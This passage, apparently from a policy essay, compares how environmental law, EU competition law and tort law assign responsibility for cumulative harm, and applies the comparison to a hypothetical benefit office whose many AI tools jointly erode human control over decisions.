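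The Council on Environmental Quality gave similar advice in its 1997 handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*. It told agencies to start from the affected resource, such as a fish stock, instead of the project, and to ask how much more stress the resource could bear. The Council also asked them to define a baseline condition for the resource and compare the stresses on it with known thresholds.

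This is a lot of work, especially if the agency has to describe every past action that contributed to the river's present state. In guidance from June 2005, the Council said that agencies generally don't have to, and can instead look at the present combined effect of past actions. For example, an agency deciding about a water intake can use today's salmon count without working out how many fish were lost to a cannery in 1890 and how many to a dam in 1960.

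The guidance is sensible for deciding whether to permit the next project, because the 10,000 fish in the river already reflect all the past damage. An agency that knows the threshold can see that 9,800 is too few without knowing the history. The history matters a great deal for working out who should repair the damage, and also when nobody knows the threshold, which is the usual situation. A stock that has fallen from 100,000 to 10,000 is probably in more danger than one that has always been at 10,000, and an assessor who describes only the present can't tell them apart.

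### When people forget the original stock

Scientists can lose this history even without guidance to leave it out. In his one-page 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the size and composition of the stocks at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Scientists thus gradually come to accept the disappearance of species.

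Suppose four generations of scientists watch the salmon in the invented river decline from 100,000 to 56,000, then to 32,000, 18,000 and 10,000. Each generation sees a serious loss of about 44% over its working life, but none sees the full 90% loss. If the decline were slower, each generation might see nothing worth reporting.

This is a rolling baseline that nobody chose. Pauly thought part of the solution was to treat old anecdotes as data. He mentions a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden. There was no market for the tuna then, and later they disappeared from those waters. An anecdote like this can't provide a population estimate, but it shows that a survey beginning in 1970 started late.

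An agency can guard against this by writing the baseline down, as air pollution law does when it measures limits from a baseline date. On the Columbia, the Council's estimate of 10 million to 16 million fish partly serves as a written baseline. The range is wide because nobody counted the fish at the time.

### Cumulative effects since 2020

The Council on Environmental Quality repealed the 1978 definition in 2020, during the first Trump administration. The new regulations covered effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the proposed action, and excluded those that the agency had no power to prevent or that would happen anyway. The 2025 proposal for endangered species contains nearly the same two exclusions.

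The Council brought cumulative effects back in 2022, under President Biden. Congress amended NEPA in 2023, and the law now requires agencies to consider a no-action alternative and the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of a proposed action, but does not use the word "cumulative". In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind the Council's binding regulations. The Council withdrew all of them that April and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. In its February 2025 guidance, the Council told agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects whether or not they are called cumulative.

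The Supreme Court then narrowed the review in a different way. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which had to approve the line, had studied the railway but had not fully analysed the additional oil drilling it would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere. A lower court held that it should have. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the Board did not have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway and that courts owe agencies substantial deference about such matters.

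The Court relied on NEPA's focus on "the proposed action". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that the Court also reaffirmed a 2004 ruling that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. The Board could not regulate oil wells, so it would have learned little about how to build a railway by studying them. This repeats the argument about discretion and has the same weakness. If ten agencies each control a tenth of the damage, and each studies only what it controls, none has to study the total damage.

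*Seven County* does not let an agency ignore distant effects of its own project. For example, the Court said that run-off that harms fish many miles downstream may still count. The agency may leave out the effects of other projects that are separate from its own or outside its control (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*).

As of late 2026, no government-wide regulation requires a cumulative analysis under NEPA. Agencies follow the statute and their own procedures, such as the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), and courts defer to the agencies on how far their analysis should extend. An impact statement still reflects past losses in its description of present conditions, but agencies can leave out other people's foreseeable projects much more easily than they could under the 1978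 definition.

Suppose the invented stock of 10,000 salmon would collapse below 9,700 instead of 9,900, and two agencies are each about to approve an intake that would kill 200 fish. Either intake alone would leave 9,800, which is above the threshold, but the two together would leave 9,600. Under the 1978 definition, each agency would have had to consider the other's plan. Now each could accurately report that its own intake leaves the stock above the threshold, and both could go ahead.

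If the salmon are listed as endangered, the Endangered Species Act provides some protection. Once the first intake has been through consultation, the deaths expected from it count in the baseline for the second, even if the first has not been built. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) would add the second intake's 200 deaths to that baseline and find jeopardy. But it would find no jeopardy when it reviewed the first intake, even though that intake uses up two-thirds of the remaining margin. The limit would therefore restrict only the agency that applied later.

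## Air pollution permits with a baseline date and a limit

The two water intakes could together destroy the salmon because nobody had set a limit in advance on the total harm from all the projects on the river. US air pollution law sets such a limit for places where the air is still fairly clean, through a programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD). Congress created it when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. National standards already limited air pollution everywhere, but on their own they would have let the air in a clean valley get worse until it only just met them.

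The Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) program starts from the baseline concentration, which is the pollution in an area at a legally defined time. It limits how much all later sources together may add, and this limit is called the increment. To get a permit to build a large plant, a company must show that the plant's emissions, combined with all other increases and reductions since the baseline, will not cause or contribute to a breach of the increment or of a national standard. A plant counts as large if it could emit at least 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on its type. States issue most of the permits under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules.

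### Two dates and three classes

The federal rule *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* uses two baseline dates. The major-source date is the same across the country. It is 6 January 1975 for sulphur dioxide and 20 October 2010 for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. If a company began building a large plant after that date, all the plant's emissions count against the increment.

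The minor-source date differs from area to area. It is the day on which a company first submits a complete application for a large project there, provided this happens after a trigger date (7 August 1977 for sulphur dioxide and 20 October 2011 for fine particles). From then on, changes at every stationary source count, including small ones. Suppose the first application in an area arrives in 2016:

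| Source of fine particles | Do its emissions count against the increment? |
|---|---|
| Large plant begun in 2009 | No |
| Large plant begun in early 2011 | Yes |
| Small workshop opened in 2014 | No |
| Large plant that applied in 2016 | Yes |
| Small workshop opened in 2017 | Yes |

The size of the increment depends on the class of the area. Class I includes the larger national parks and wilderness areas that existed in August 1977, and nearly everywhere else is Class II. States can move some areas to Class III, which allows more pollution, but none had done so when the EPA reviewed the programme in its *Guidance on Significant Impact Levels for Ozone and Fine Particles* (2018). These are the increments in micrograms per cubic metre of air:

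| | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, annual average | 4 | 8 |
| Fine particles, 24-hour maximum | 9 | 18 |
| Sulphur dioxide, annual average | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24-hour maximum | 91 | 182 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 3-hour maximum | 512 | 700 |

In Class I areas, the annual increment for fine particles is only 1. The national standards still apply everywhere, and the annual standard for fine particles has been 9 since 2024. A Class II valley with a baseline of 4 may use its full increment of 4 and rise to 8, but one with a baseline of 7 may rise only by 2, to 9. In July 2026, a court refused the government's request to throw out the 2024 standard, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026).

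### How the last applicant is refused

Suppose five companies apply, one after another, to build identical plants in a Class II valley with a baseline of 4. Each plant would add 0.9 micrograms to the annual average at the same spot.

| Applicant | Its own addition | Total added since the baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | Permit |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | Permit |
| Third | 0.9 | 2.7 | Permit |
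| Fourth | 0.9 | 3.6 | Permit |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 4.5 | Refusal |

The fifth plant adds the same 0.9 as the first, whichever other plants are already there, as in the equal-steps example. The regulator refuses it because only 0.4 of the increment is left. That is a good reason to stop the pollution there, but it doesn't make the fifth company more responsible for the pollution than the others.

The fifth company could redesign its plant to add no more than 0.4, or get an existing plant to cut its emissions enough to make room. Every large new plant must also use the best available pollution controls, taking cost into account, which limits how much of the increment each early plant uses. But early applicants still get their permits first, and there may be no increment left for a cleaner or more useful plant that applies later.

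### Pollution that the baseline accepts

The minor-source date is partly arbitrary because it depends on when a large company happens to apply. Suppose the increment is 4 micrograms, and small businesses in each of two towns add 2 micrograms between 2012 and 2020. In one town, a large company applied at the start of 2012, so the small businesses have used half the increment. In the other, the first large application came at the end of 2020, so their pollution is part of the baseline and the whole increment remains.

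The scheme also allows whatever pollution existed before the dates. A valley that started at 2 micrograms may rise to 6, while one that started at 5 may rise to 9. If an old plant in the second valley closes after the minor-source date, cutting pollution by 2, new plants may add 6 instead of 4 because the valley's limit stays at 9.

After the dates are settled, regulators still have to work out how much pollution has increased since then. They usually take a source's emissions on a given date to be its average over the previous 24 months, but they may use another period if it is more representative. Thirty years after the programme began, the EPA (2007) was still proposing refinements to how regulators calculate increases.

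A separate baseline determines whether a change to an existing plant needs a permit. The owner of a power plant may use any 24 consecutive months from the previous five years as the baseline, and other owners may generally choose from the previous ten. Suppose a factory emitted 100 tons of fine particles a year in its two busiest years and has emitted 70 a year since. If an expansion would raise this to 105, the increase is 5 tons over the busy years and 35 over recent ones. The threshold is 10 tons, so the owner avoids a permit review for fine particles by choosing the busy years. The factory's actual emissions still count when the next applicant calculates how much of the increment is left.

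In July, the DC Circuit upheld an EPA policy on such changes but left room for lawsuits over individual cases (Guillén, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*).

### Sources too small for the full calculation

Calculating the combined effect of every source in an area is slow and expensive. Regulators have therefore long used significant impact levels, thresholds below which they consider added pollution too small to matter. If a plant's addition is below the level, its owner may not have to do the full calculation. Competition law has a similar exemption for companies with small market shares.

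In 2010, the EPA wrote such levels for fine particles into its binding rules. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. It pointed out that a plant adding 1 microgram to the 24-hour figure would be below the level of 1.2 but would still breach the national standard of 35 if the air was already at that limit. It also argued that an unlimited number of plants below the level could together break the standard or the increment. For example, eight plants that each added 1.15 would together add 9.2, which is more than the Class II increment of 9.

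In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the automatic exemption without deciding whether the EPA could ever use significant impact levels. The EPA had already conceded that its rule was flawed, because the text did not let regulators demand the full calculation from a small source when there was reason to, as the agency had intended. The court left in place a separate provision under which a plant above the level counts as contributing to a breach of a national standard, since that provision does not imply that a plant below the level is harmless.

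The court also struck down a related exemption that let some applicants skip the measurements of existing air, lasting up to a year, that are otherwise required before applying for a permit. It held that Congress's requirement to take these measurements was too strict for the EPA to waive. If an area's air is just below a limit, even a plant whose effect is too small to measure accurately can push it over, and regulators can't know how close it is without measuring.

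In 2018, the EPA reintroduced the levels as non-binding guidance and gave a new justification for them, based on natural variation in air quality. It resampled the data from each monitor thousands of times to see how much the average could vary by chance. Wayland and Mathias (2024), in *Supplement to the Guidance on Significant Impact Levels*, repeated the analysis with newer data. At a typical monitor, the variation they chose as a cutoff was 1.4% of the annual average. Taking 1.4% of the national standard of 9 micrograms gives the current recommended level of 0.13, down from 0.2 in 2018. For the increment in Class I areas, the recommended level is 0.03.

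The EPA reasons that so small an addition does not contribute meaningfully to a breach, because nobody could distinguish it from ordinary variation. This reasoning works for one plant, but ordinary variation can raise or lower pollution, while every new plant raises it. About 31 plants just below the level would use up the whole Class II increment of 4, and a change of that size would be easy to detect.

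The levels also stay the same when an area has almost no increment left. In 2010, the EPA warned that such levels might be unsuitable where existing sources had used up a substantial portion of the increment. In its 2018 guidance, the EPA presents the new levels as suitable even there. Regulators may also use them to excuse a plant after the full calculation has predicted a breach, because the plant's own contribution to the breach is too small. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit's test for salmon gets stricter as the danger to the fish grows.

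The refused plant in the valley would have raised the total addition from 3.6 to 4.5. If eight separately owned plants each added 0.11 instead, the total would reach 4.48, which also exceeds the increment, but a regulator following the guidance could approve all eight. The fifth company could not get the same result by splitting its own plant into eight neighbouring ones, because the federal rule treats facilities as one source if they are in the same industry, on adjacent land and under common control. The rule does not group plants owned by unrelated companies.

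Regulators may ask any of the eight for a full calculation if they see cause for concern. The Sierra Club challenged the 2018 guidance, but in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020) the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because regulators are free to ignore the guidance and must justify each permit separately if they follow it. The court did not decide whether the Act allows the exemption, and opponents can still challenge individual permits. The EPA had said it might write a binding rule once it had seen how regulators used the levels, but as of July 2026, the paragraph that had contained the 2010 exemption was still empty.

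### An increment for human control

A scheme like this needs a measurable quantity, a regulator who can see all the sources, and an agreed limit. Air pollution only partly meets the first two conditions. Many fine particles form in the air from gases, and for years the EPA thought it technically unsound to prescribe particular models for calculating one plant's contribution to them. Many small sources never need a PSD permit.

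Much of the reason for limiting pollution is to prevent illness, but the increment measures a concentration that rises before people get ill. Nobody can measure human control as directly as a monitor measures particles, but the benefit office could similarly track an early sign of its loss, such as how many claims its staff can process in a week without AI. If they could process 1,000 before the first tool arrived, the office might decide never to let the number fall below 700. In the threshold example, this would give an earlier warning than tracking control itself, because the staff's ability to work by hand would probably have been falling since the first tool.

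The office's director can see all ten tools, but no regulator can see every AI system that affects people's control over a whole country. Brookings' count of federal AI uses, for example, leaves out private employers and the chatbots people use at home. One AI supplier can also serve thousands of offices and change its product overnight, whereas a factory stays in one place.

There is no agreed limit on the loss of human control, but setting one may be the easiest condition to meet. The EPA did not need to find a natural threshold at exactly 4 micrograms before adopting that increment, and the stricter limit in national parks reflects a political choice about which places deserve the most protection. A legislature could likewise require more human control in courts and elections than in parking offices. People would disagree about where to set the limits, as they do about how much pollution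 to accept in return for jobs.

A limit on lost control would need stricter rules for restoring the allowance than pollution permits do. A plant's emissions stop when it closes, so it is reasonable to let another plant use its allowance. But the benefit office's former caseworkers don't come back when it withdraws a tool, so it should count the loss until other people can do the job.

It would also need to measure its baseline early. The D.C. Circuit inferred that Congress wanted to know how clean the air was before a company applied to build. The benefit office can find out how many claims its staff could process without AI only while it still employs people who know how to process them.

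## Beer contracts in European competition law

A regulator who issues air pollution permits can refuse a plant before anyone builds it. Competition authorities often act only after firms have signed thousands of contracts that together keep new rivals out, and they must then decide which of those contracts are unlawful. European judges developed a test for this in disputes over beer contracts.

Breweries often lend publicans money or equipment, or lease them a pub, on favourable terms. In return, the publican agrees to sell only that brewery's beer for some years, an arrangement called a tie. Suppose a country has 10,000 pubs and one signs a tie. A new brewer can still sell to the other 9,999. If 9,900 pubs sign, the 100 that remain may be too few to pay for a delivery network. But cancelling any one tie would give the new brewer only one more pub, so each tie's leave-one-out loss is almost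 zero.

Each tie may also be a good deal for the publican who signs it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on vertical restraints* (2022), which cover contracts between suppliers and their buyers, accept that a customer can gain from a tie if the supplier pays enough for it. The Commission adds that it would be wrong to conclude from this that all the ties together are good for customers, especially if they keep new suppliers out.

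### The pub in Frankfurt

The leading decision is the European Court of Justice's *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991). In 1985, Delimitis rented a pub in Frankfurt from the Henninger brewery. He had to buy beer from Henninger and soft drinks from its subsidiaries, and he owed a penalty if he bought less than 132 hectolitres of beer a year. When he left at the end of 1986, Henninger kept about 6,000 marks of his deposit for rent, the penalty and other costs. He sued to get it back, arguing that European law made the contract void.

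The rule he relied on, now Article 101 of the EU treaty, prohibits agreements that appreciably restrict competition. Even if a tie isn't meant to restrict competition, a judge has to examine its effects, and the Court had held in 1967 that these include its combined effects with other contracts. The German judges asked whether it was enough that some 60% of German outlets were tied, and whether the size of the brewery mattered. The Court set out a two-step test, without naming a percentage, and left the German judges to apply it.

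### Whether the ties close the market

The judge first considers all the similar contracts together, whichever brewery signed them, and asks whether they make it hard for a newcomer to enter the market or for a small competitor to grow. In this case, the market was beer sold in Germany for drinking on the premises. The answer depends on how many outlets are tied, for how long, and for how much of their beer.

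A high proportion of tied pubs isn't enough by itself to establish that newcomers are shut out of the market. A newcomer might buy an existing brewery along with its pubs, open new pubs, or sell through independent wholesalers. The judge also considers how loyal drinkers are to existing brands and whether the market is still growing. If newcomers have a real chance of entering despite the ties, none of the contracts restricts competition, and the case ends.

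This step comes close to using the joint non-deployment baseline, with ties in place of AI systems. The European Commission says that assessing a contract means comparing the market with the contract's restrictions to the market without them. Taken alone, that description would imply a leave-one-out comparison, which hardly any pub's contract would fail. *Delimitis* prevents this by requiring the judge to consider the whole bundle of contracts.

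The comparison is only approximate, because a market can be hard to enter for several reasons. If drinkers were so loyal to their usual brands that a newcomer would fail even if every pub were free to choose its suppliers, removing all the ties would change little. A judge who looked only at how hard the market was to enter would blame the ties for a difficulty caused by the drinkers' loyalty.

### Which breweries are responsible

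If the ties close the market, the judge asks whether this brewery's contracts contribute appreciably to the closure. The answer depends on the brewery's market share, the proportion of all outlets tied to it, and the length of its contracts. If its contribution is insignificant, the prohibition does not cover its contracts.

The judge estimates how much of the whole bundle of ties this brewery supplied, based on how many pubs it tied and for how long. The judge doesn't have to imagine the market without this brewery's ties, a comparison that would often show no effect because the other breweries' ties would still keep newcomers out. As with a Shapley share, equal breweries are equally responsible, but the judge doesn't work out what would happen under every combination of breweries.

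The judge also counts all of a brewery's ties together. If the judge assessed each pub's tie separately, even the largest brewery would appear to contribute almost nothing. The benefit office's leave-one-out losses changed for the same reason when an assessor treated five tools from one supplier as a single package.

Here is the test applied to the threshold example, in which control falls from 100 to 0 when the office adds its sixth tool:

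| Tools in the office | Joint loss | Each tool's part of the total | Leave-one-out loss, each tool | Tools held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Not considered | 0 | None |
| 6 | 100 | 1/6 | 100 | All six |
| 10 | 100 | 1/10 | 0 | All ten |

With ten tools, the leave-one-out baseline attributes no loss of human control to any of them. The *Delimitis* test measures the full loss and makes all ten responsible, provided that a tenth of it is appreciable. The order in which the tools arrived doesn't matter under this test, whereas an air pollution permit scheme would refuse only the sixth. The method for sharing blame among warehouse robots would have assigned blame to an eleventh tool that only printed letterheads. *Delimitis* excludes that tool because it counts only contracts of a similar type, and printing letterheads doesn't take decisions away from people.

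### The 30% and 5% thresholds

The Court did not say how large a contribution has to be to count as appreciable. The Commission suggested figures in its 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance. It considers a cumulative closing effect unlikely if parallel networks of contracts cover less than 30% of the market. Where one exists, it generally treats a supplier with a market share of 5% or less as making no significant contribution. This is stricter than the usual limit of 15% for a contract between firms that don't compete with each other. According to Jones Day's *EU Commission Adopts Revised Safe Harbor Rules for Minor Agreements* (2014), firms keep the notice's protection if they exceed a limit by no more than 2 percentage points during two years.

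Both figures are still in use. The European Commission relied on them in its 2022 guidelines, and the regulation those guidelines explain remains in force. However, the Court confirmed in a later dispute over fuel supply that the notice does not bind the member states. The legal publisher Sdu summarises the case.

The guidelines also contain higher figures for the closure step. For goods sold to consumers in shops or pubs, the Commission thinks a closing effect is unlikely below 40% if no supplier has a market share of 30% or more. For goods that other firms use in production, the figure is 50%.

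The 5% figure is ambiguous because the Commission applies it to a supplier's whole market share in one passage and only to its tied sales in another. A brewery with 12% of the market that sells a third of its beer through tied pubs has a tied share of 4%, so it exceeds the threshold only by the first measure.

The threshold works well when a few large firms cause most of the harm. In an example from the guidelines, a market leader ties retailers that account for 36% of sales, and ten smaller competitors together tie another 10%. If each of the ten ties about 1%, only the leader is responsible. Releasing the leader's retailers would cut the tied share from 46% to 10%, so ignoring the smaller competitors leaves little of the harm in place.

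### Twenty breweries below the threshold

Suppose twenty breweries each supply 4.8% of the market, all through tied pubs. Together they tie 96%, which leaves 4% for a newcomer that needs 10% to cover its costs. The market is closed, but each brewery is below 5%, so a judge who followed the notice would hold none of them responsible, and all their contracts would remain lawful. The significant impact levels for air pollution leave a similar gap for small plants.

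The European Commission considers a cumulative effect unlikely if the largest supplier has less than 30% of the market and the five largest together have less than 50%. Here the figures are 4.8% and 24%, so the Commission might not even consider who was responsible.

This presumption is partly reasonable. Twenty breweries of equal size probably compete hard with each other, and a newcomer could buy one of them. But that would give it only 8.8% of the market, including the untied pubs, so it would have to buy a second. There would then be fewer competitors, although drinkers might still benefit if the newcomer was better than the breweries it replaced.

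*Delimitis* also applies the prohibition to a small brewery whose ties are manifestly longer than the market average, because a small brewery that ties its pubs for many years may close the market as much as a stronger one that regularly releases them. This test would catch one brewery with twenty-year contracts in a market where five years is normal. But it has the same weakness as a rolling baseline. If all twenty breweries moved to twenty-year contracts, the average would rise to twenty years and none would stand out.

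The Commission can also act against a whole market. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022) exempts most contracts between suppliers and buyers from the prohibition if neither side has more than 30% of its market, and the exemption covers exclusive ties of up to five years. Where similar restrictions cover more than 50% of a market, the Commission may remove the exemption for all of them by a further regulation. This wouldn't help the newcomer much, because the prohibition doesn't apply to a brewery whose contribution is insignificant, so that brewery doesn't need the exemption.

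The gap comes from using the same fixed cut-off for each firm however many firms there are. If the benefit office had forty tools, each would be 2.5% of the total, and all forty would be exempt under a 5% cut-off even though people had lost all control. A legislature could avoid the problem by limiting the length of ties for all breweries, large or small, since it would then not need to show that any particular brewery had closed the market. However, this would also restrict harmless contracts in markets that are still open.

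### Contracts that are easy to leave

In *Neste Markkinointi Oy v Yötuuli Ky and Others* (2000), the European Court of Justice applied the contribution step to petrol stations. A Finnish company, Yötuuli, had agreed in 1986 to sell only one supplier's fuel for ten years. After that, it could leave at any time with a year's notice, but in June 1998 it gave about a week's. The supplier, by then part of Neste, claimed compensation, and Yötuuli replied that the contract was void.

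The Finnish court had already found that exclusive contracts closed most of the country's fuel market. Neste supplied 573 of Finland's 1,799 stations, so its network as a whole was well above any threshold. But only 27 of Neste's stations had contracts like Yötuuli's, which they could end with a year's notice. Most of the others were tied for fixed terms of several years.

The Commission argued that judges should assess a supplier's network as a whole, because any way of dividing it would be arbitrary. The Court disagreed and held that the 27 contracts did not contribute significantly to closing the market and were therefore lawful, even if Neste's other contracts were not.

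The Court's reason was specific to petrol stations, which normally sell one brand of fuel whether or not their contracts require it, while a pub can easily sell several beers. The length of time a station must stay with its supplier is therefore what keeps rivals out. A new supplier also needs time to refit the station, so the Court thought a year's notice was reasonable for both sides.

Suppose all 1,000 stations in a country are tied and a newcomer needs 150. If the contracts last ten years and expire at an even rate, 100 stations become available each year, and the newcomer would have to win all of them for a year and a half. If every station can leave with a year's notice, the newcomer can make offers to all 1,000 at once and open with 150 a year later. The proportion of tied stations is 100% in both cases, but the market is much more open in the second.

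Dividing a network creates an opportunity for evasion. Neste could have sorted its 573 stations into 22 groups of about 26 and called each group insignificant. The Court guarded against this by allowing division only in exceptional cases, and only by an objective criterion that affects how closed the market is. It also relied on the fact that the short-notice contracts made up a very small part of the network. It did not decide how it would rule if all 573 stations could leave with a year's notice.

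A contractual right to leave or to buy elsewhere may mean little in practice. In *Langnese Iglo GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), shops could end their exclusive ice-cream contracts with six months' notice, but the contracts lasted about two and a half years. The Court of First Instance held that the prohibition applied. Delimitis's contract allowed him to buy beer from other EU countries, but the European Court of Justice held that such a permission counts only if it gives foreign suppliers a real chance to sell to the pub. The permission was worthless if the 132 hectolitres he had to buy under the contract were most of what the pub could sell.

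The same is true in the benefit office, where a right to cancel a tool with a month's notice is of little use once the caseworkers have retired. The office has to drop five of its ten tools to regain any control, so how long that takes depends on how many it can drop at once. If staff need a year to take back the work of each tool and can manage only one at a time, regaining control will take five years, however short the notice periods are.

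### When liability depends on other firms

The main objection to the test is that a contract can become unlawful because of what other firms do. Advocate General Walter Van Gerven, who advised the Court in *Delimitis*, wrote in an opinion published by lagen.nu that a contract prohibited only for its cumulative effect is prohibited because of "factors unconnected with the agreement in question". He added that the parties generally know little about these factors and that a national court would find them extremely hard to assess.

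In the benefit office, the first five vendors would not be responsible until somebody sold the office a sixth tool. Then all six would be, although the first five had changed nothing. The reverse can also happen. In an English case reported by Estates Gazette, the tie in a pub's lease stopped being prohibited when another company became the landlord. The lease was the same, but the circumstances that had made the tie unlawful were gone.

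One reply is that the effect of a contract depends on other contracts. A tie that is harmless in an open market can help keep rivals out of a crowded one, and a rule that ignored this would have to ban harmless ties or allow harmful ones. The refused plant in the air pollution example was also unlucky in what its neighbours had done. Tort law sometimes holds a person liable for harm that others would have caused anyway.

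The consequences for the firms are also limited. The Court held that only the prohibited parts of a contract are void if the rest can be separated from them. The European Commission cannot withdraw an individual contract's exemption retroactively, and it must give at least six months' notice before removing the exemption for a whole market. A vendor of AI tools could accept similar terms more easily than a fine for a sale that was lawful at the time.

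This reply doesn't help a firm that cannot find out what the others are doing. A large brewery can estimate how many pubs are tied, but a publican probably can't. The 5% threshold largely solves the problem for small suppliers, since each needs to know only its own sales and the size of the market. But it also lets the twenty breweries keep their market closed. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but would leave more small firms unsure whether their contracts were valid. The benefit office can provide the information more easily, because it knows how many tools it has bought and could tell each vendor before the vendor signs.

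## Harms with more causes than they needed

Part of a brewery's contracts may be void if it helped to close a market, but a defendant in tort law, under which people sue over injuries, may have to pay for the whole injury. Courts therefore need a rule for deciding who caused the injury, and they usually use the but-for test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a private summary of US case law that judges often follow, counts conduct as a factual cause when "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct".

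Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, explains that a careful judge applies the test by imagining that the defendant acted lawfully and everything else stayed the same, then asking whether the injury would probably still have happened. For a speeding driver who hit a pedestrian, the baseline is the same driver at a safe speed, not an empty road. This leave-one-out baseline removes only the wrongful part of what one person did.

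### Two fires

The but-for test works well in most lawsuits, but not when a harm had more causes than it needed. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1920), Jacob Anderson said that sparks from a locomotive had started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great forest fires arrived. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin.

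Suppose the two fires merged and either alone would have destroyed the property. The property would have burned even without the railway's fire, so that fire fails the but-for test. The other fire fails for the same reason, so under that test, neither fire caused the destruction. The court held that the railway was still liable if its fire was a "material element" in the destruction, and Anderson kept the $2,162.83 the jury had awarded him.

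Two failures to act can excuse each other in the same way. Robertson describes an Alabama case from 1928 in which a company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver ran into someone without pressing the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have made a difference without the other, so the court's reasoning cleared both the company and the driver. A benefit office could have this problem if a tool's override button was broken and the clerk never tried to press it.

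### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Each fire could have done the damage alone, unlike the mills in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904. In that case, 26 mill owners each put a small amount of pollution into a creek, and together they made it stinking and useless. No single mill was necessary or sufficient for this result. The court held the owners liable by treating them as though they had acted together, although they had no agreement.

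In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that doesn't need this fiction. He defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. An assessor looks for a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, then checks whether the set would still be enough without the condition in question. The railway's fire, the dry weather and the property's position were together enough to destroy the property. The weather and the position would not have been enough without the railway's fire, so the fire was a cause.

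Robertson supposes that 20 of the 26 mills would have been enough to ruin the creek. Each mill then belongs to a set of 20 that would be enough to ruin it, but not without that mill, so all 26 are causes.

In the threshold example, the office has ten tools and people lose all control once it has six. The fraud filter and any five of the other nine tools are enough to remove people's control, but those five alone are not. One such set is enough to make the filter a cause, and there are 126. The same reasoning applies to every tool, so all ten are causes, although the leave-one-out loss for each is zero. An eleventh tool that only prints letterheads is not a cause, because any set that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

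Wright's test changes the baseline by letting the assessor compare six tools with five instead of ten with nine, even though the office never stopped at five or six.

Wright's test gives only a yes or no answer, and that answer depends on how the assessor describes the harm. In the percentage example, 100 systems each remove 3% of the remaining control. If the harm is "control fell below 10 points", 76 systems are enough to produce it, so each of the 100 is a cause under Wright's test but not under the but-for test. If the harm is "control fell to exactly 4.8 points", every system was necessary, and each is a cause under both tests.

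### Trivial contributors and innocent causes

Section 27 of the Restatement covers harms with several sufficient causes. Its main rule concerns acts that would each have been enough alone, like the two fires, but an official comment extends it to any act that was necessary to at least one set of acts sufficient for the harm. Robertson objects that this counts too many acts as causes. He imagines seven people leaning carelessly on a car parked at a mountain overlook, each with 33% of the force needed to push it over the edge. An eighth, Harriet, adds 1%. Any three of the others supply 99%, so Harriet completes a sufficient set and counts as a cause of the crash under the comment.

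Section 36 of the Restatement deals with this by excusing anyone whose contribution to a sufficient set was trivial. Its drafters presented the exclusion as a matter of fairness and cost. Robertson replies that Harriet should not be held liable because no ordinary person would say she did any harm, and that the courts that excused trivial contributors had said much the same. As of 2009, he had found no court decision that used these sets. Weigand, a practising lawyer, later also urged restraint in replacing the but-for test.

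The UK Supreme Court has since accepted the underlying idea in insurance law. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*, a dispute over businesses' losses during the Covid-19 pandemic, it held that an insured event could cause a loss in combination with many similar uninsured events, even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself.

Section 36 avoids one fault of the 5% threshold in European competition law. According to its commentary, a contribution is trivial if it "pales by comparison" with the others in the set. Among forty equal tools, no contribution is trivial by this test, so all forty remain causes. But the test can still fail when contributions are unequal. Suppose one vendor supplies 60% of what it takes to remove people's control, and a hundred small vendors each supply 0.5%. Each small vendor's part looks trivial beside the large one's, so a court might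 excuse all hundred, even though the large vendor needed their combined contribution to remove that control.

It also matters whether the other cause was someone's fault. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, points out that section 27 settles only who caused a harm, and leaves the amount of damages to a separate part of the Restatement. He sets out how a draft of that part dealt with two causes that would each produce the same loss:

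| The other cause | Both act at the same moment | The other cause comes later, but before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's wrongdoing | Both wrongdoers may have to pay | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss |
| Nature or another innocent cause | The draft takes no position | The wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to that point |

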